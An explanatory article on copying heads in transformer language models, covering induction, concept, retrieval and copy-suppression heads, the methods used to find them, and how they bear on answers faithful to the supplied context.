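# Copying heads in transformers and their role in keeping answers faithful to context

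## What does an attention head do, and what does it mean to be faithful to context?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. When one of these models answers a question about a document, it can draw on the document, on what it learned in training, or on both. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in the text to another. A copying head is an attention head that raises the probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) it attends to, or of a token with the same meaning. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described such heads in very small models, and researchers have since looked for them in large ones. Part of the interest is practical, because anyone who wants a model to stick to the contract or medical record in its prompt has reason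 to ask which parts of the network bring that text into the answer.

Suppose a model's training data all date from when Lindgren ran the Harbour Museum, so the model learned Lindgren as the director's name. The museum then appoints Okafor, and a user pastes in the press release and asks who the director is. The prompt amounts to "The Harbour Museum has appointed Okafor as director. Who is the director of the Harbour Museum? The director is". The user wants the next word to be Okafor, but without the press release the model would answer Lindgren.

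### From the prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens. A real tokenizer might break Okafor into two or three pieces, but suppose that each surname is a single token. The model looks up a vector for every token, its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From then on each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. Layers never overwrite this vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so after $\ell$ layers the vector at a given position is a sum:

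$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{FFN}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ added, and $\text{FFN}_k$ is what that layer's feed-forward part added. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this view central to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, because it lets researchers break a model's output into contributions from individual components. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component subtracts it.

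A feed-forward layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Researchers often describe these layers as a store of learned facts, which makes them a likely source of the name Lindgren. Experiments have found that the layers tend to play this role, but the architecture doesn't require it.

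Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, a head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. The model predicts the word after "The director is" at the last position, but the name Okafor appears many tokens earlier, so an attention head, or a chain of them, has to carry it to the last position.

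After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Okafor's logit is the dot product of the final vector with Okafor's row. If the model always outputs its most probable token, its answer to the museum question depends on whether Okafor's logit is larger than Lindgren's.

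### Reading and writing

Each attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel, and each head independently adds its own output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the layer joins the heads' results together and multiplies them by one large matrix. A single head works in a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide.

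A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position $t$ should take from position $j$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of the head's width. A softmax over all available positions then gives weights that add up to one. Write $\alpha_{t,j}$ for the weight on position $j$, $v_j$ for the value vector there, and $W_O$ for the head's output matrix. The contribution from position $j$ is then

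$$o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O\, v_j$$

and the head's whole output at $t$ is the sum of these terms over $j$.

The formula has two halves. Queries and keys form the QK circuit, which determines $\alpha_{t,j}$ and so which positions the head reads. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given what it has read. ("Reading" and "writing" are the field's usual terms for these matrix multiplications.) Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only toy models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This is not true of a full-sized model, because its feed-forward layers are nonlinear, but each head can still be split into the two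 circuits.

For a head to carry the new name directly, both halves have to cooperate. The QK circuit must put weight on Okafor's position, and the OV circuit must write something that points towards Okafor's row of the unembedding matrix. With $u$ for that row, the head's direct contribution to Okafor's logit from position $j$ is

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\; u^{\top} W_O\, v_j$$

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate how much a head's attention to a phrase can differ from its effect on the answer. In their example, the right answer is the name Yuki, and the evidence for it is a phrase about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on that phrase but adds practically nothing to Yuki's logit. Another puts only 0.08 there but adds 1.3, which multiplies Yuki's odds against a rival with an unchanged logit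 by about 3.7. Someone who looked only at attention weights would wrongly pick the first head.

The product $\phi$ is also incomplete, because it measures only a head's contribution through the direct path to the logits. It leaves out what a head contributes by writing something that a later head or feed-forward layer converts into the name.

The literature often discusses two kinds of copying head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers identify retrieval heads by measuring how often a head attends to the same token that the model is generating when the answer lies in a long context.

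### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The experimenter sets a head's output to zero, or replaces it with an average over many prompts, which keeps the rest of the network closer to the values it normally handles. If Okafor's probability then collapses, the model relied on that head for this prompt. If nothing changes, the head may still contribute, because a second head may supply the same information. A collapse can also mislead, because removing some heads damages everything the model does. Gema and colleagues therefore also checked whether models without the ablated heads could still match cities to countries and do simple sums.

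Activation patching swaps in a value from another run. Suppose that two prompts differ only in the name, Okafor in one and Petrov in the other. The experimenter saves a head's output from the Okafor run, inserts it into the Petrov run, and watches whether the answer moves. With $M$ for Okafor's logit minus Petrov's, the usual score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{Petrov}}}{M_{\text{Okafor}} - M_{\text{Petrov}}}$$

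A value near 1 means that this head alone transferred most of the difference, and a value near 0 means that it transferred little. Values can also fall outside this range. Ablation therefore gives evidence about whether a component is necessary, and this kind of patching gives evidence about whether it is sufficient, but their results often differ. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour.

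The logit lens reads a model's intermediate layers without intervening on them. It multiplies the residual stream at a given layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the network ended there, and lists the tokens that score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, where one test involved copying. The prompt contained the words "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word became the top-ranked token only in the very last layers. On the museum prompt, the lens could show the layer at which Okafor's score passes Lindgren's, but not which component caused the change or whether later layers use what the lens decodes. The method also relies on intermediate vectors sharing the format of the final one, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*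 (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

### What counts as faithful

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, while contextual knowledge comes from the prompt. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised contradictions between the two as knowledge conflicts. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that updated information is a common cause. It is the cause in the museum example, where the contextual answer is Okafor and the parametric answer is Lindgren. *DisentQA* (2022) uses a similar example, the question of who is president of the United States, and trains a model to give two answers, one from the context and one from its parametric knowledge.

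Conflicts of this kind matter most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt along with the question. The model may not use the right document even when the search finds it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that, for questions about geography, ordinary accuracy tests can hide this failure because a model that ignores the supplied text but can answer correctly without it scores the same as one that relied on the text. Experimenters can tell the two apart by supplying text that conflicts with the model's unaided answer, provided they know what that answer is. *Task Matters* (2025) sets a strict standard for this, counting an answer as the model's own belief only if the model gives it under every rewording of the question and rejects the alternatives.

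An answer is faithful to context when it agrees with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true. If the press release were a forgery and Lindgren still ran the museum, the faithful answer would be "Okafor" even though the true answer would be "Lindgren". *HalluLens* (2025) describes one test that relies on this difference between faithfulness and truth, FaithEval, which includes passages that contradict common sense. Models often answer from common sense instead of the passage. *GRACE* (2026) accepts any claim that the context supports directly or that follows from it by valid deduction, so a faithful answer doesn't have to copy the context word for word.

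*GRACE* also distinguishes process faithfulness, which is whether a model's stated reasoning reflects its internal workings. For example, a model could write "according to the press release" and then give an answer that came from its weights. The terminology is not settled. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses "contextual" and "parametric" for the faithfulness of written-out reasoning, which is a different subject from faithfulness to context.

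If the press release never names the new director, a faithful model should decline to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark that pairs each question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and a minimally changed one that lacks it. Most of the 39 models tested answered too readily. Gemma-4-31B answered in 23% of the cases where it should have abstained, and abstained in 7.5% of those where it should have answered. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 28% and 6%, or 57% and 2% when it reasoned at length before answering. Only some of these unsupported answers come from parametric knowledge. The researchers count those separately, as cases where the model gives the correct answer although the evidence for it is missing.

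Recent models almost always follow evidence in the prompt when nothing else there competes with it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence that asserted a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models gave their own answer before seeing the contradicting sentence. Models were also less likely to follow the sentence when the fact was well known. In the second set-up, Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 85% of cases for the least popular subjects and 54% for the most popular. Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, the five models followed the document only 6 to 71% of the time, which is what such a prompt calls for.

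The wording of the document may explain why some older studies found models less faithful to context. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models in the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. That study swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the surrounding details still fitted the original answer. Another team used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

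So a current model given the short museum prompt would very probably answer Okafor. It is more likely to answer Lindgren if it has already said Lindgren earlier in the conversation, or if Lindgren is famous. Three questions about its internals remain. Which heads carry the name from the press release to the last position? How can researchers tell those heads from others that attend to the name but write nothing useful? And when a model still answers Lindgren, could more of its heads be made to carry the evidence?

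## How does an attention head copy from the context?

When a head attends to a token, what it writes depends only on its weights and on what it reads there, so researchers can study the OV circuit without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues did this first in a very simple transformer, with one layer of attention heads, no feed-forward layer and no normalisation.

### The token-to-token matrix

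When a head in such a model reads position $j$, the residual stream there holds nothing but the embedding of the token at $j$. Let $x_j$ be a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else, and let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, so that the stream is $W_E x_j$. With $W_V$ for the head's value matrix, $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, and $\alpha_{t,j}$ and $W_O$ as before, position $j$ contributes

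$$\alpha_{t,j}\; W_U W_O W_V W_E\, x_j$$

to the logits at $t$. The four matrices multiply out to a single one, $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column belongs to a source token, the one the head attends to, and each row belongs to a token whose logit may change. Multiplying $M$ by $x_j$ just picks out a column. If a head puts all its attention on Okafor, Okafor's column lists what it adds to every logit, including Lindgren's.

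The diagonal of $M$ holds each token's effect on its own logit. If the diagonal entries are large and positive, and every other entry in each column is smaller, the head copies: it raises the logit of whichever token it attends to more than any other logit. This mechanism isn't specific to museums or directors, so the same head could copy a surname that the model had never seen next to the word "director".

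With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries. But everything the head moves passes through perhaps 64 dimensions, so the rank of $M$ is at most 64. A matrix of such low rank can't have a nonzero diagonal entry for each of the 50,000 tokens and zeros everywhere else. The head therefore also boosts tokens other than the one it copies, and in the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined, these were similar tokens.

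Most heads in the one-layer models used a large share of their capacity for copying. Their QK circuits mostly directed attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of the copying worked around quirks of the tokenizer. For example, the name "Ralph" is a single token when it follows a space, but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, such as after an opening quotation mark. When the current token was "R", some heads attended back to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the logit for "alph".

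Splitting a head into two circuits also limits it, because what the head writes about a source token doesn't depend on the position it writes to. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head that attends to "keep" and helps to complete both "in mind" and "at bay" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

### A single score for copying

Nobody can read billions of entries for every head, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary and settled on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted mix of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. The mix might be all plural words, say, or one word in several capitalisations. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head with nearly all positive eigenvalues is unlikely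 to have got them by chance. The usual score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

It is 1 when every non-zero eigenvalue is real and positive, −1 when every one is real and negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. (Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator.)

A two-token vocabulary is enough to show how the score works and where it fails. In these four matrices, the columns are source tokens, as before.

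| Rows of $M$ | Eigenvalues | Score | Full attention to the first token adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 to the first token, 1 to the second |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 to the first token, 1 to the second |
| (3, 0), (4, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 | 3 to the first token, 4 to the second |
| (−1, −2), (3, 4) | 2 and 1 | 1 | −1 to the first token, 3 to the second |

The first matrix copies the attended token by raising its logit by one relative to the other token's, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The second matrix swaps the tokens and has a score of 0.

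The third matrix has the same eigenvalues as the first, so it also gets a perfect score, but it doesn't copy the first token. Attending to that token raises the second token's logit more than the first's, so the first token's probability falls. With the fourth matrix, attending to the first token even lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases, which arise because a matrix's eigenvectors need not be at right angles.

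The eigenvalues always sum to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. A positive score therefore guarantees only that tokens raise their own logits on average. A stricter check would count how many tokens raise their own logit more than any other token's. Both tokens pass this check in the first matrix, but only the second passes in the third and fourth. Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue score because it agreed with what they saw when inspecting the matrices by hand. By that score, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads.

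Later papers use the score in slightly different ways. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues, although the score can be negative, and applies it to QK as well as OV matrices. One QK matrix in its two-head model scored −0.65. *ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting when a RAG system's answer departs from its documents, treats computing the eigenvalues in a large model as impractical and estimates the balance of positive and negative ones from the trace. The trace can be misleading, since one eigenvalue of 10 outweighs nine of −1. It is also possible to avoid the large computation, because the much smaller matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only as wide as the head, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $M$. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of shortcut in their code.

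A more serious problem is that $M$ describes a head that reads token embeddings alone. A head in layer 20 of a large model reads a residual stream to which 19 earlier layers have added their output. For such a head, $M$ is an idealisation, and experimenters have to check it against what the head does on real text.

### The induction circuit

A copying OV circuit is useful only if the head attends to the right token. Suppose a document says "Director Okafor opened the east wing" and the word "Director" appears again a page later. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word. The pattern is A B ... A, where A is "Director" and B is "Okafor", and the head needs to attend to B.

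A single layer can't do this for arbitrary tokens. The query at the second "Director" comes from the token "Director", and the key at Okafor's position comes from the token "Okafor", so that key contains no information that "Director" came just before. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B (here "Okafor") and the second A ("Director") start with no shared information, and a first layer has to supply it. Elhage and colleagues found a circuit in two-layer models that works as follows.

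1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at Okafor's position attends one place back, to "Director", and adds a vector for "Director" to the stream. Okafor's position now holds the embedding of "Okafor" plus a tag for the token before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these updated streams, and its key matrix picks up the tag. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds another head's keys.
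3. The query at the second "Director" matches the key with the "Director" tag, so most of the attention goes to Okafor's position.
4. The induction head's OV circuit is a copying matrix, so Okafor's logit rises.

The match in step 3 involves another token-to-token matrix. Let $a$ be the one-hot vector of the current token and $b$ that of the token just before the source position, and let $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ be the previous-token head's OV matrix. Up to scaling, the part of the attention score that comes from the tag is

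$$a^{\top}\, W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\; b$$

If the matrix between $a$ and $b$ has a strong diagonal, the score is high when the two tokens are the same. Softmax then sharpens the difference. If the matching position scores 6 and twenty other positions score 0, it gets about 95% of the attention.

Okafor's position now carries information about two tokens. The circuit has to keep them separate, or the induction head might copy "Director" as well. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the previous-token head remaps what it copies, so "Director" as a tag is a different vector from "Director" as an ordinary embedding. The induction head uses the tag in its keys and the embedding in its output.

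Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. They ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads attended to the token that was about to recur. They also computed eigenvalue scores for each head's matching matrix and OV matrix, and every induction head scored very high on both. This second check wasn't circular. They had picked these heads partly because their keys depended strongly on the first layer, but a strong dependence isn't necessarily a positive match. They later found that a software bug had affected their diagram of which heads feed into which. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the four steps above are the minimal form of the circuit.

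The product $\phi$ leaves out contributions like that of the previous-token head. The induction heads depended on this head completely, even though it need not add anything directly to the logit of the final answer.

Feed-forward layers make this kind of weight analysis much harder, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must do prefix matching, meaning it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token or the most recent ones. It must also copy, meaning its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The paper measures prefix matching as the average attention to the right positions in a 25-token sequence repeated four times. It measures copying by comparing how much a head raises the attended token's logit with how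 much it raises the logits of all tokens in the sample. In small attention-only models, this copying measure correlated well with the eigenvalue score.

The term "copy head" can be confusing because *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the part that attends one token back. In an induction circuit, that part is the previous-token head, which copies into the next position's residual stream. A separate head, the induction head, copies to the output.

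### When the match is looser

Literal induction does little for question answering, as the museum prompt from earlier shows. The prompt ends with "The director is", so the current token is "is", which was followed by "the" earlier in "Who is the director". A strict induction head would therefore promote "the". Promoting "Okafor" requires a head, or a chain of heads, that uses a looser match than an identical token.

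Olsson and colleagues proposed that many induction heads match loosely, so that an earlier pair of tokens A B can inform the prediction after a later token that only resembles A. They also suggested that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in a model's predictions as its context grows. They rated their evidence for this as causal in small models but only correlational in large ones.

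Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found a clear case of loose matching in a four-layer transformer that they had trained on algebra. Each sequence listed facts such as "kc = f", in which the letters stood for elements of mathematical groups. The letters' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to learn them from the context. One head did nearly all the copying. When the researchers took its output on a sequence that already contained the queried fact and patched it into one that didn't, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.91 on average. Patching any other head raised it by at most 0.08. Given "kc =", the copying head attended to the answer in an earlier "kc = f". If that fact was missing but the reversed "ck = f" was there, it attended to the reversed fact instead.

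In some groups the order of multiplication matters, so the reversed fact can give a wrong answer. The head still promoted the token it attended to more than 97% of the time. When the experimenters inserted a false "kc = j" beside the true fact, the head attended to both answers and raised both. So this head promoted the text it matched, whether or not it was correct. Faithfulness to context requires something similar, but with a head like this, matching the wrong text also leads directly to a wrong answer.

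### Exact tokens and whole concepts

Elhage and colleagues noticed early on that "copying" has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, some heads carried a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb endings but doesn't reproduce any single token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that large models have two separate sets of induction heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

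To find the second kind of head, they used words that a tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by the word, and then the same string again. At the end of the repeated string, just before the word would have recurred, they recorded each head's output and patched it into a second prompt whose first half was unrelated. They then supplied the "w" and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. A head that carries only the next token would not be expected to raise the probability of the one after it, so a rise suggests that the head carried the whole word. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

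They applied both scores to every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 1,024 names and phrases. The top heads on the two lists hardly overlapped. Patching single heads also made the second of two random tokens slightly more likely, but the largest such effect was at least three times smaller than for real words, so concept heads don't simply copy longer strings. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attended to the last token of the next word, where earlier research had found that models gather a word's meaning. The division isn't perfect, since head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B (layer 11, head 2) had the third-highest token-copying score but also attended to the ends of words.

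Ablation separated the routes more convincingly. The models saw a list of ten words and had to continue a second list that contained their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or exact copies. The experimenters replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with averages over unrelated text. The main results for Llama-2-7B were these:

- Without its top concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, and copied nonsense tokens as well as before.
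- Without its top token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning.
- Copying ordinary English words survived both ablations, since either route can do it.

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9B, the effect of removing token heads was less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase text it was supposed to repeat. It turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a Python loop, rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression. These are selected examples, and the researchers chose 32 because removing more heads stopped the copying altogether. Still, they suggest a type of error that matters for documents. The first paraphrase kept most of the meaning but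 dropped "not without pleasure", and omitting a phrase of that length from a contract can change what the contract means.

Feucht and colleagues also tested what the concept heads carry. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese. The heads had transferred a meaning that the rest of the network could express in the prompt's target language. A concept head could similarly carry the evidence for an answer worded differently from the document.

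### The two routes in competition

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for both routes in a task where they can give different answers. The task uses short passages that introduce a technician as "he" and then, in the next sentence, a customer as "she". The model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The right answer, "he", is in the context, and people almost never get it wrong. Adding a second person to the passage lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 90% to 49% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 93% to 82%.

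The researchers treated "technician plus he" as a concept that a head might copy as a unit, and repetition of the most recent pronoun as token copying. They ranked heads for each route by patching, with 50 passages per route, and ablated the top-ranked heads on another 50. The concept heads gave these results:

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change after removing as many random heads |
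|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In three of the six models, a few dozen heads or fewer accounted for most of this ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen heads mattered no more than random ones, and the researchers think that model's concept route is spread over more heads.

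They found no such compact group for token copying. OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.44 only after they removed 72 heads, and removing 72 random heads instead lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Accuracy also rose in Llama-3.1-8B, but the reported gain of 0.40 doesn't match the reported accuracies of 0.48 and 0.76.

Trinley and colleagues read these gains as a sign that the routes compete, so that silencing one lets the other take effect. That may be right, but in their example for this test, the most recent pronoun is also the correct one. A head that repeated it would have helped, so the gain needs further explanation. They also selected their heads using pronoun passages rather than the word-copying prompts of Feucht and colleagues, so it is unclear whether these are the same heads that handle translation.

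The researchers also located the parts of the residual stream that determined the chosen pronoun. The part tied to the pronoun stated in the passage overlapped heavily with the part tied to the stereotype for the occupation, such as "she" for a nurse. They conclude that both use the concept route. If so, a strong concept route doesn't guarantee a faithful answer, because the unit it retrieves may come from the model's parametric knowledge instead of the text.

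### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads do the reverse of copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve heads. Researchers studying narrow tasks had already noticed that this head, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), made the correct answer less likely, but nobody had a good explanation of why a model would learn to do this.

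In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Attention head L10H7 then attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Similarly, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head lowers the probability of a third "Adobe" right after the second. On ordinary text, this improves the model's predictions because early layers copy too readily.

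McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of token-to-token matrices as before, but replaced each token's bare embedding with the output of the first feed-forward layer, which is closer to what later heads read. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry in this head's OV matrix was among the ten most negative in its column. Copying heads have a positive diagonal, so this head's eigenvalue score should be negative instead.

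One test of L10H7's QK matrix used a vector for the token the model was about to predict as the query. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was the one for that same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token. So L10H7's attention depends largely on which token the model is about to output, whereas an induction head's depends on the current token.

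To find out how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, they stripped away everything else. They kept the head's output only from source tokens that the model was already strongly predicting, and only the component that lowered those tokens' logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For comparison, they also removed the head's whole direct effect on the output. The share explained is

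$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769$$

averaged over a large sample of web text. Copy suppression therefore accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect, and for 88% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most. The remaining 23% is unexplained, and the account doesn't predict exactly how strongly the head will act on a given prompt.

Suppression makes it harder to measure copying heads by removing them. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", GPT-2 small relies on name-mover heads, which copy "John" to the output. When "John" is already predicted, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, lower its logit. If an experimenter ablates the three main name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so John's logit falls by less than the name movers had been adding. McDougall and colleagues found that reduced suppression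 accounted for 39% of this difference. Most of the rest came from other heads that began copying the name after the ablation.

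## How are copying heads found, and how many are there?

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to analyze by hand. The eigenvalue test uses only a head's weights and suits heads that read bare token embeddings. For large models, researchers mostly run the model on a document and record what its heads do. Some record where each head attends while the model generates its answer. Others record where it attends while the model processes the question, or how much it adds to the answer's logit. These tests produce different lists of heads, so the choice of test affects which heads a researcher would strengthen as copying heads and which they would try to recruit for copying.

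### Counting copied tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term "retrieval head" and the score that most later work starts from. They used a needle test, in which a short sentence (the needle) sits somewhere in a long, unrelated text and the model has to answer a question that only the needle answers. For each token that the model generates, they checked which position a given head attended to most. The head earns credit if that position is inside the needle and holds the very token the model is generating. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ earned credit for,

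$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "The new director of the Harbour Museum is Okafor." and the model repeats it word for word. If each word and the full stop are one token each, the sentence has ten tokens. Four heads might score as follows.

| Head | Tokens it earns credit for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything except the full stop | 9/10 = 0.9 |
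| B | "Harbour" and "Museum" | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| C | "Okafor" | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| D | None | 0 |

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 runs per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion points per length. They set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. Head C is right at this threshold, even though it follows the one word that answers the question, because the score gives "of" the same weight as "Okafor".

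The models tested were Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5, which date from 2023 and early 2024. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero and 25% to 52% scored between those values. The familiar figure of about 5% therefore depends on the 0.1 threshold. If a single copied token were enough to qualify, 27% to 55% of heads would be retrieval heads.

The strongest heads copied at least one token in every context. There were 12 such heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases. When the needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, for example, some heads copied "eating a sandwich" and others copied "in Dolores Park".

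Further training barely changed which heads were copying heads. When Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further for chat or longer texts, the heads' scores correlated above 0.8. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, which they attributed to different pretraining. But this low correlation is weak evidence that the families' heads differ. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could have equivalent heads in different positions.

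The larger limitation is that the score doesn't measure what a head writes. The suppression head L10H7 in GPT-2 small attends to whichever token the model is about to output, which is the behavior this test scores, and then lowers that token's logit. A head like that could earn a high retrieval score while making the answer less likely. Masking the top-scoring heads damages recall, which is evidence that the group as a whole helps, but individual heads in it could still suppress the answer.

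### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, objected that the needle test rewards word-for-word copying in artificial text, and so may miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning. They scored heads by how much attention flows from the question to the passages that matter. With $q$ for the question's tokens, $D^*$ for the tokens of the relevant passages, and $A_h^{i \to j}$ for the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$,

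$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\, \sum_{j \in D^*} A_h^{i \to j}$$

A score of 0.2 means that the average question token puts 20% of its attention on relevant passages. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and the experimenter needs to know which passages are relevant but doesn't need the answer. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to rank the heads. The ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated it on three separate samples of 128 questions, any two of the top-64 lists shared at least 50 heads.

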